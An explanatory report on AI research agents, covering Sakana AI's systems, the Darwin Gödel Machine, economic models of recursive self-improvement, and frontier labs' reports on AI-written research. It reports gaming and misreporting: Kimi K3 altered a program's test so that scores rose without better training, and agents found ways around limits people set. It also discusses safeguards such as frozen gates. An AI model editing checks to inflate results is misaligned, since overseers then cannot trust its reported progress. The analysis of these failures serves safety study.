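These points don't make it likely that the two papers were good, but they leave open how often a current agent would succeed. The rate could be quite different for a more routine question.

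According to Anthropic, people were still better than Claude at choosing goals in 2026. Here people had already chosen the question, and the agents failed at a more basic judgement, deciding what evidence would answer it.

Other tests have found the same weakness. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of more than 25,000 runs. About half of the reasoning traces the researchers analysed contained untested claims, and agents rarely revised a belief because of the evidence. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which the models also missed basic flaws in their experiments, including a hypothesis too simple to support any conclusion. But these agents gave up too easily in a different way, dropping a whole idea over a minor coding error. In both projects the agents misjudged how much a failed experiment had shown.

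Results are more mixed in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 20 tasks. The agents came close to an expert baseline at finding the internal signals that distinguish one concept from another, but did much worse at using such signals to steer a model's behaviour. How rigorously an agent tested a hypothesis and whether it looked for good counterexamples mattered more than how many things it tried.

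### Sakana AI's successor system

In October 2026 Sakana AI released a new system built to fix several of these faults. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, do the work at every stage. Several agents can explore different hypotheses in parallel and share their findings after each cycle.

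Each cycle begins with an agent that can read earlier results but can't run anything. It must write a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions a valid test must meet. A second agent then runs the experiment and checks it against the rubric. At the end of the search, the system runs baselines and ablation studies on the best program, changing one thing at a time. When it writes the paper, it must link each claim to the supporting data, and a separate agent checks the paper for exaggeration. These steps address the weak controls and overstated results of the earlier versions.

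The new system leaves more of the choice of question to people, though. It needs a starting program, a scoring program and a description of the goal. An agent can draft these from a short brief, but so far this works reliably only for simple tasks. Lange and colleagues prepared the five research tasks in their main comparison by hand. Unlike both versions of The AI Scientist, the system also has no explicit literature search when forming ideas, although its agents often search the web anyway.

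Only one paper made with the system has gone through outside peer review, and people directed that project throughout. The paper is about error diffusion, an old method of training neural networks without backpropagation, which is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change.

| Part of the project | What people did | What a development version of the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose to extend error diffusion | Nothing |
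| Standards | Picked the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics | Worked within them |
| Image classification | Checked the results | Found a way to handle more than two classes and to stabilise training |
| Control tasks | Moved the best version to the new setting and prepared the environments | Adapted the method and tried variants |
| Manuscript | Checked code, results and every reference, and corrected claims | Wrote the first draft |
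| Response to reviewers | Revised the paper | Nothing |

The artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong acceptance, one weak acceptance and one weak rejection. Before submitting it, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. They changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two performed about equally well. They also removed citations that did not support the text and added a missing citation to the original work on error diffusion.

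As with Intology's Zochi, people did too much of the work for this to show that AI can do research alone. Lange and colleagues themselves call the paper the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool.

### Whether stronger models would be enough

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on the scaffold as well as the underlying model's capabilities. Their experiments give this only modest support. Across 70 runs, changing the coding agent made little difference when the model stayed the same, while changing the model mattered more. When they stopped parallel workers from sharing what they had learned, the search slowed, but the final scores were not significantly different. Neither experiment compares the whole system with the same model working alone.

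In one of their case studies, an agent had to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed how the program tested the trained model. The new test took several answers to each problem instead of one and counted the most common answer. Accuracy rose, but the training was no better. The stated goal was better training, but neither the task description nor any rubric required the test to stay the same. The automatic checks passed these programs, and people found the change only when they reviewed the code by hand.

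A person who knew why the score mattered would not have needed that rule. It is unclear whether a stronger model would behave better, because a model can understand a task and still take a shortcut. Either way, someone has to think of the missing rule or inspect the results.

A more encouraging case involved Doc-to-LoRA, a published method that turns a document into a small set of changes to a model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about it without the text in its prompt. The method handles a long document in pieces and tends to mix up facts from different pieces. The system, running on Claude Opus 5, tried redesigning the network and adding training objectives, with little effect. It then found that the errors came from how the method combined the pieces. Letting the question determine which pieces to use raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%.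 None of the other approaches had exceeded 51.7%.

The agents in the shadow evaluations never managed this kind of change of direction. The circumstances were easier here, since people had chosen the method and the problem, and the system could use the score after each attempt to see whether it was making progress. The test was also artificial, because the model had to find four-digit numbers hidden in long texts. Still, the agent did work out where the fault lay.

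### Whether agents narrow the range of ideas

Scoring each idea's novelty separately can miss repetition across the whole set. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a thousand ideas that each look new compared with the published literature but are variations on a handful of templates. The survey also cites an experiment in which an agent's ideas received higher novelty ratings than human experts' ideas, although the agent often repeated itself.

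The largest study of the whole set is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, by Tang and Yang (2026). They combined five ways of generating ideas, one of them based on The AI Scientist, with five language models, and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. Each idea started from five related papers. To compare ideas, Tang and Yang turned each text into an embedding that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between two embeddings u and v as

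d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the texts differ more in meaning. The breadth of a set is the average distance between its members.

| Measure | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
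| Citation score (for AI ideas, the score of similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than the human papers. Mixing models or frameworks increased the variety only slightly, and the average distance between ideas from different sources was about 0.57. Only 10.5% of the ideas included a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method.

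The study's design probably explains some of these gaps. An idea that draws on five papers is likely to blend them, and blends lie closer together than the papers they come from. The comparison of distances is also uneven, because the human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while the agents had to build on all five. The 10.5% would be more informative alongside a figure for human papers, since people also mostly work on questions that others have already asked.

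The choice of models is another limit. Four of the five were open models with at most 35 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The fifth was GPT-5.4. Only for GPT-5.4 were the human papers that resembled the model's ideas cited about as often as the human follow-up work. Yet its ideas were less varied than those of any smaller model. These data therefore show no sign that a stronger model explores more widely, though one model is limited evidence.

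The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) discusses evidence that this clustering may be built into current models, in which case adding agents would not fix it. It also describes methods that deliberately search for variety. How people use the models matters too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) points to earlier work suggesting that language models can narrow or widen a group's thinking.

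A company that automates its research could reasonably accept a modest loss of variety in exchange for many more ideas. The loss would be more serious if the company relied on one model for all its proposals, because every agent would then tend to overlook the same things.

### What a checkable answer changes

In their March 2026 Nature article, Lu and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI could produce anything like the great conceptual leaps of science. Eight months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

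The proof reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, and they would have found any obvious combination of existing methods. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

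We learn less from the proof about choosing what to research, because the question was already famous. Nobody had to decide whether it deserved the effort, or what would count as an answer. The checker also did much of the judging of whether the result was right. A system with access to Lean can try a great many arguments, most of them bad, and keep only steps that are certainly valid. Finding a promising route still takes some judgement, but the checker flags failed steps, so the system cannot mistake them for valid ones.

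*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that needed about ten ideas to find one that improved on a given paper, and cites a larger project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real advances. Suppose a test of those 5,000 ideas passed all 21 good ones but also, by mistake, 5% of the rest. About 249 bad ideas would remain alongside the 21 good ones. A test as reliable as a proof checker would leave only the 21.

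*The Little Scientist* (2026) classes The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer as a weak verifier because the reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the work. The paper recommends running code against an automatic test instead.

Parts of AI research do have such tests. A company can measure how fast a model trains, how well it predicts text or how many programming problems it solves. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts on such goals, including training a small language model faster. The lesson from mathematics should apply best to this work, and the Doc-to-LoRA result is consistent with that.

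Even here, the tests are less trustworthy than a proof checker. If a Lean statement correctly expresses the intended claim, a proof that passes establishes that claim. A training method's score may rise because of luck, leaked test data or an agent changing the test, as Kimi K3 did. Running more experiments reduces the role of luck but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

There is no automatic test for whether a question is worth researching. The answer may become clear only years later, when others have built on the work or abandoned it. Mathematics has the same difficulty, since Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is important.

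AI reviewers might eventually fill part of this gap. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the faults that the agents ignored. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could serve as a training signal, so that models learn judgement the way they learned to code. But the reviewers saw only bad papers in that experiment, so it is unclear whether they can recognise good work or would reject nearly everything.

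Favaro and Clark's argument that AI can speed up research without good judgement is also unresolved. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving known scores, agents like those in their test could already do much of the work.

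## Whether its findings can improve the next AI system

Nobody has reported using a finding by The AI Scientist to improve a later AI system, including later versions of itself. Other Sakana AI projects come closer, including one in which an agent rewrites its own code. But none has shown progress speeding up from one round to the next, which recursive self-improvement depends on. In the main public estimate for the AI industry as a whole, the feedback is too weak for progress to accelerate by itself, but a plausible change to one of the estimate's inputs would reverse that conclusion.

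### What a loop requires

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Writers have since used the term "recursive self-improvement" for several versions of this idea. METR (2026) notes that some apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for AI that improves itself without people.

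Improving the next AI system, in any of the stronger senses, requires three steps. Someone or something finds a change that makes AI better, the next system adopts it, and that system then does research so much better that the following round goes faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people, agents and automated tests can share this work, so no program has to rewrite itself. It also warns that changing one component for the better may not make the whole system better at research.

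### The AI Scientist's record

The AI Scientist's positive results, such as the image-style generator with two branches, come from toy problems, and its best-known paper reports a method that did not help. Even a sound positive result would not show that a method improves larger AI systems, because the experiments used tiny models and small data sets.

That gap is probably wide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how much better methods have reduced the computing power needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The reduction was a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and about 2.5 a year for frontier models. Much of the progress therefore came from methods that mainly help large models. A search that trains only small models would miss those methods, and might select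 ones that don't help large models.

Getting a finding adopted is a separate obstacle. Lu and colleagues built the system on other companies' foundation models, so even if it had found a better training method, they could not have used it to train Claude. They could and did change the scaffold, but people designed the tree search to fix weaknesses that people had noticed, and the published account describes no case of the system's own findings improving it. The scores of its papers rose because other companies released better models.

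A finding could still reach the frontier laboratories through publication. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole could speed itself up even though no single company's research would, provided the papers contain something worth copying.

Reviews of The AI Scientist's finished papers probably add little to its later work. The system's design lets the model read these reviews before proposing new ideas, but in the 2024 tests the team had it generate ideas without waiting for them, so that more of the work could run in parallel. The team saw no drop in the average score, though the scores came from an AI reviewer, which might have missed a small effect.

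### Sakana AI projects that come closer

The 2024 project LLM-Squared focused on training models with human preferences, a step that matters for commercial models. After pretraining, developers commonly show a model pairs of answers and tell it which one people preferred. A training objective turns those preferences into a number that training minimises, and some objectives work better than others. According to Sakana AI, a language model in the project produced the DiscoPOP objective by writing new objectives over several generations, each building on what had worked before.

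DiscoPOP is a better way to train a language model, which is the kind of finding The AI Scientist lacks. Sakana AI does not report using a model trained with DiscoPOP to look for a still better objective. Such a second round might not have gone faster, because training a model to give answers that people prefer does not necessarily make it better at inventing training objectives.

ShinkaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same approach to programs in general. It starts with a working program and a way to score it, and language models propose changes to the code. The software uses earlier results to decide which programs to build on, and it filters out proposals that are too similar to previous ones. It is designed to need few trials, and Sakana AI reports that it solved a hard optimisation problem with 150.

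One result in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few. Training can go wrong if a few experts get most of the work, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. The paper's code combines a main balancing penalty with an extra one for experts that get too little work. The extra penalty varies with entropy, a measure of how evenly the work is spread. Sakana AI says the new penalty improves these models.

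Outside researchers tested ShinkaEvolve on a related problem, distributing the experts across chips so that no chip is overloaded. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes how they started with an open-source program from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That program sorts the experts by load and assigns each in turn to the least busy chip with room for it. ShinkaEvolve produced a version that processes all the experts at once and assigns them in a zigzag order, so that each chip gets a mix of heavily and lightly used ones. The new program balanced the load equally well and ran 13 times as fast. The search took about five hours and cost less than $15.

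That is a useful result at a very low price, but only the placement program gets faster. If placement took 2% of the time needed to run a model, making it 13 times as fast would make the whole run about 1.9% faster. Many small savings like this add up, so large companies have good reason to pursue them, but each saving can be made only once.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with the University of British Columbia, comes closest of these projects to a real loop. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. In practice, useful proofs of that kind could not be found. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine does not require a proof and accepts a change if it does well in tests.

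*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents, adds the successful ones to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive holds more than the current best agent, the search can return to a line that first looked unpromising. Sakana AI reports a gain of 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, which more than doubled the starting score.

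Modifying an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Here the improvements go back into the system that found them and affect the skill it uses to find more. But the total gain does not show that later rounds brought faster improvement than earlier ones, because a 30-point rise could equally come from large early steps followed by small ones.

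Also, an agent that is good at solving software problems is not necessarily good at producing better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to what a self-improvement loop needs, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants.

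| System | What it improves | Reported result | Does the result go back into the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Small experimental models | A paper above a workshop's threshold, with a negative result | No |
| LLM-Squared | The objective for training a language model | DiscoPOP | No report of it |
| ShinkaEvolve | Any program that software can score | A new balancing penalty, and expert placement 13 times as fast | No report of it |
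| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | 30 points more on SWE-bench | Yes, in every round |

### Improving a scaffold and improving a model

All of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains come from changes to its scaffold. The agent can write itself better tools and ways of working, but the foundation model it calls does not change.

Changes to a scaffold take effect at once, and a developer can undo them. The survey describes one system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Improving a model takes much longer because somebody has to train it, and training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money. DiscoPOP and the balancing penalty are improvements of this slower kind, since they help only after someone has used them to train a model.

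A better model helps with everything people build on it. A scaffold mostly helps a model use its existing abilities more fully, for example by letting it retry after an error, so scaffolding adds less once the model already uses those abilities well. In Lange and colleagues' tests of Sakana AI's newest research system, changing the model mattered more than changing the coding agent around it. A new model can also make old scaffolding unnecessary. Much of The AI Scientist's search budget went to repairing programs that crashed, and a model that writes working code does not need most of the scaffolding for those repairs.

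A company that improves only its scaffolds therefore depends on others for the larger gains. Until late 2026 Sakana AI was in this position.

### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

Sakana AI launched its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026 to use AI systems to improve the models that power them. It plans to develop what it calls agent-native models, designed from the start to plan and use tools. These would power a version of The AI Scientist, which would help build better agent-native models. Later, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. The company ultimately wants countries and institutions without enormous data centres to be able to build their own advanced AI.

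The plan depends on self-improvement working with modest computing power. Sakana AI says the gains should compound on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". It cites as evidence ShinkaEvolve's 150 trials and ALE-Agent's first-place finish against 804 human participants in a programming contest.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The company says ALE-Agent won by learning from its failures and not by "burning more inference", meaning using more computing power while it runs. But in the same announcement, it credits the win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", which is the same thing. The company's agents have also relied on foundation models that others trained at great expense, which is not included in the modest budgets.

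On 26 October 2026, at a symposium in Tokyo, Sakana AI (2026) announced that it would start pretraining its own language models. It had previously adapted open models made by others. The new series is provisionally named Sakana Sawara. The company planned to start training the first, small model in December and release it in spring 2027 if all went well, with a larger model to follow.

Takuya Akiba, the company's chief scientist, said that full control over the model and its training recipe would allow a broader range of self-improvement research. Akiba also said that the AI the company uses in its research is "probably not our own models". Part of it could be Sawara next time, and Sawara could then help develop its own successor. Akiba called this "fractional RSI". The name is fair, since people and other companies' models still do most of the work. Sawara has not yet helped develop a successor.

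Akiba described progress in language models as computing power multiplied by research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. By that formula, a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's computing power would need ten times the rival's research efficiency to keep up. Akiba also cited an estimate that OpenAI spends only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs, to show that developing models is mostly trial and error. The estimate also suggests that large companies use most of their extra computing power to run more experiments, which would make it harder for a small laboratory to keep up.

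The loop also has to work better than waiting for other companies to release new models. David Ha told the symposium that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history. If a new Sawara takes a year to build, it has to be more useful to the Lab in developing its successor than the latest model another company has released in the meantime.

Other parts of the company are less committed to the idea. In September, Sakana AI (2026) announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to look for alternatives to today's methods, and wrote that the next breakthrough might come from self-improvement or "from somewhere else". At the symposium, Robert Lange of the self-improvement team compared many current research agents to "hyperparameter tuning on steroids". Lange said they can rewrite code but do not explore ideas as broadly as human researchers do.

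### Why a loop needs trustworthy measurement

An automated loop adopts whatever scores best and builds on it, so a fault in the measurement affects all the work that follows. When a person misreads one experiment, by contrast, colleagues may notice before much depends on it.

The leaks of later text in The AI Scientist's language-model runs show how this could happen. A language model learns by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The training code must hide the later tokens, or the model could copy the answer. If they leak through, the prediction error falls sharply, but the model is useless for writing because the later tokens do not exist until it has written them. A loop that adopted such a change would build a worse model while its recorded scores improved.

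Smaller errors also compound. Suppose each round improves a system by 4%, but a flawed test shows 10%. After ten rounds, the system would appear to have improved by a factor of 2.6, when it had really improved by a factor of 1.5. If the test rewarded changes that made the system worse, its score could rise while its real performance fell.

Sakana AI reports having met such failures in two years of building these systems:

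- searches that drift away from the conditions they were meant for
- changes that pass benchmarks and then fail in real use
- agents that find ways around the limits people set

The company calls these "the central engineering problem" of recursive self-improvement, a more sober description than most of its announcement. Most of its best results come from problems with an automatic score, so it has had many chances to see how agents exploit such scores.

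At the symposium, Sebastian Risi described a safeguard for the Lab's work on robots called a "frozen gate". It accepts an improvement only if the gain appears repeatedly in several evaluations, is statistically sound and carries over to tasks not used in the search. The gate is "frozen" because its criteria stay fixed while the rest of the system changes.

These conditions are sensible and would stop many lucky results, but they would not necessarily stop the leak. If the gate ran the altered code on new text, the model could copy the answers there too and pass every test. The gate needs its own code, and ideally a different kind of test, such as having the model write something. A fixed set of tasks also becomes less reliable with use, because after thousands of attempts some changes will suit those particular tasks by chance.

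The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents for new agents. Its designers present this as a limitation, but it is also a related safeguard. Other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let agents change the procedure that generates their modifications. This brings the systems closer to full self-improvement and makes it more important to keep the tests out of the agents' reach.

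### When one round speeds up the next

Even a loop with perfect measurement might not accelerate. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made 70% of the work of developing AI instantaneous. By Amdahl's law, development would be at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. That would be a very large speedup, but it would happen only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner.

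Economists have a standard model for this. Let A be the level of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the speed, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as AI gets better.

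Suppose AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the resulting doubling times if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. The values are illustrations, not estimates.

| β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years |
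| 1.0 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 1.32 times as long as the last | 47 years |

In the top row, the doublings get so short that A would become infinite after 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to prevent it. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

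### Estimates of the loop's strength

In a paper first released in July 2026 and revised in September, economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR tried to work out which case applies. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training.

Past data suggest that this did not happen before AI began to contribute. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report similar findings for software and AI methods, including some from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's work for Forethought, which studies whether automated AI research could set off an explosion in software progress. That would need a further boost from AI itself.

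To measure that boost, the economists link three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They assume that it triples every year.
- Research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI. They assume that this also roughly triples every year.
- AI capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

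On these assumptions, research effort must triple each year to keep efficiency growing at its present rate. If AI alone is to supply that increase, each of the seven points gained in a year must raise research effort by about 15%. If each point raised it by more than that, progress would accelerate by itself. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The economists roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. They spread a fourfold productivity gain, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold over the same period to reach the threshold.

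In the growth formula, the 9% figure means that R rises in proportion to about A^0.6 rather than A. Each doubling of A would then take about 15% longer than the last, even with the favourable values λ = 1 and β = 0.8.

The 9% figure may well be too high, because the economists think the staff overestimated their gains. But it is an average over about a year and a half, and the economists expect the effect of each further point to be growing, so the latest points could be worth much more than 9%.

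The threshold is just as uncertain. The economists cite another estimate, covering every stage of training, in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But laboratories now use far more AI in their research than they did when these trends were measured, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but it is not yet enough to determine whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

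An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency. AI can at most double the speed of such code, however good it becomes at improving it. Gains of this kind, such as ShinkaEvolve's placement program, are easy to check, so agents are likely to find them first. Progress might surge while these gains last and then slow down, unless AI also gets better at work that is harder to test.

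AI could also get much better at optimising AI without improving as much at other work. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might then show up in training costs and programming benchmarks long before it had much effect on the wider economy.

In its note on the paper, METR concludes that it cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Forecasters it surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 8%.

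### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The main dispute is over what happens when AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments they learn from.

The benefit of adding researchers depends on how far their work can substitute for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose research effort equals L^(1/3) × E^(2/3), where L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and E is the computing power for experiments. Ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would then produce only 2.2 times the research effort. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of labor and computing power, the extra researchers would add nothing. If researchers could largely do without experiments, they would add far more.

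Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, had earlier tried to settle this by looking at how companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing power changed, but their results were inconclusive. The group suggests that laboratories could give teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

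There is a second way for chips to hold back progress. If better methods pay off mainly in large models, as the pretraining figures suggest, then an automated researcher could design methods that nobody has the computing power to use. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme version,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing power. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the methods achieve nothing until someone adds chips.

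They also give a reason to doubt that this has to be so. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. If they had been short of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them. Sakana AI's bet on modest computing power depends on something like this being true.

More capable AI can also earn money to buy more chips, which would ease the bottleneck. This is slower than changing software, because data centres take time to build and often meet local opposition. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a separate report by Phil Trammell, one of its authors, who argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay runaway self-improvement even after AI does all the research.

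The choice of experiments affects how much a shortage of computing power slows research. A researcher who needs ten runs to learn what another learns from one uses ten times the computing power for the same result. Agents that propose many similar ideas, or test them on too little data to settle the question, make poor use of scarce chips. If AI systems became better than people at choosing experiments, laboratories could learn more with the same chips, and one of Sakana AI's size would gain more from that than from faster code.

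## What AI companies report about their own research

The companies that train frontier models report that AI now writes most of their code. They have weaker evidence that research itself has become faster. Anthropic believes its research is faster, but less than twice as fast. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, and a month later its chief gave a more enthusiastic account. OpenAI released data showing a sudden improvement in pretraining this year, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much of it AI caused. All of this comes from the companies' own records, and the figures measure different things.

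### Code, tasks and speed at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic also reported in the filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements to investors, so the numbers are probably accurate. But they only show who wrote the code. An engineer who spends a morning working out what a training run needs and then has Claude write the program adds as much to Claude's share as one who leaves both tasks to Claude.

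Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and the word does need a definition. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human intervention. "Leads" presumably means AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

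The Chinese technology site ITHome explains Anthropic's method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher.

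The ratings may be biased because Claude was grading its own work. Work records also favour whoever writes the most. A rater can easily find a plan that Claude wrote, but may never learn that a researcher had ruled out two others without writing it down. These biases could inflate the 26%, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% in six months if the method stayed the same. The rise could still exaggerate how much the model improved, because it depends on tasks crossing a threshold. At least 64% of the work was at the collaboration level in August, so a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks into the next category at once.

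Neither figure measures the speed of research, which Anthropic addressed in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thinks AI assistance has made its AI research significantly faster, but does not yet believe it has doubled the speed. This is the most relevant of the company's estimates and also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have moved without Claude. It is well below the fourfold productivity gain that staff had reported in a survey. Both could be right, because a researcher who gets four times as much done may still have to wait for chips.

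Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor these measures, among other things, and could at least check some of Claude's ratings by asking the people who did the work.

### Why more code need not mean as much more progress

Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

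How much follows from such a figure depends on how much code contributes to research. A simple model of the same general kind is

research output = C^s × W^(1−s)

where C is the amount of code, W is everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them, and s is the weight of code. If W stays the same and C becomes k times as large, output becomes k^s times as large. The table gives the results for the two increases that Anthropic has reported.

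| Weight of code, s | Output with 8 times the code | Output with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.33 | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.50 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |

If research in the third quarter was less than twice as fast and the 45-fold increase is right, s must be below about 0.18. Alternatively, a line of code may be worth less than it was in 2024. Code that takes almost no effort to write will include experiments nobody would have bothered with before, and some of it will be longer than necessary.

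Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the same kind of gap among software developers generally, as MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages described the same developers, 2.8 times the activity would have brought 1.3 times the releases, giving an s of about 0.25.

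The study is about software products, so that number does not apply to AI research. One release may also contain more than it used to, and downloads depend on how much software people want. But the reason for the gap also applies to research. Before a program reaches users, somebody has to decide it is worth making, test it and fix the problems they find, and AI had not sped up these steps equally. Similarly, a change to a training method has to work in experiments at several sizes before anyone tries it in an expensive run.

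Companies have felt this most in checking. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) describes review as the next bottleneck, and The Decoder noted the same problem in Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself. Automated tests don't remove the need for review. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

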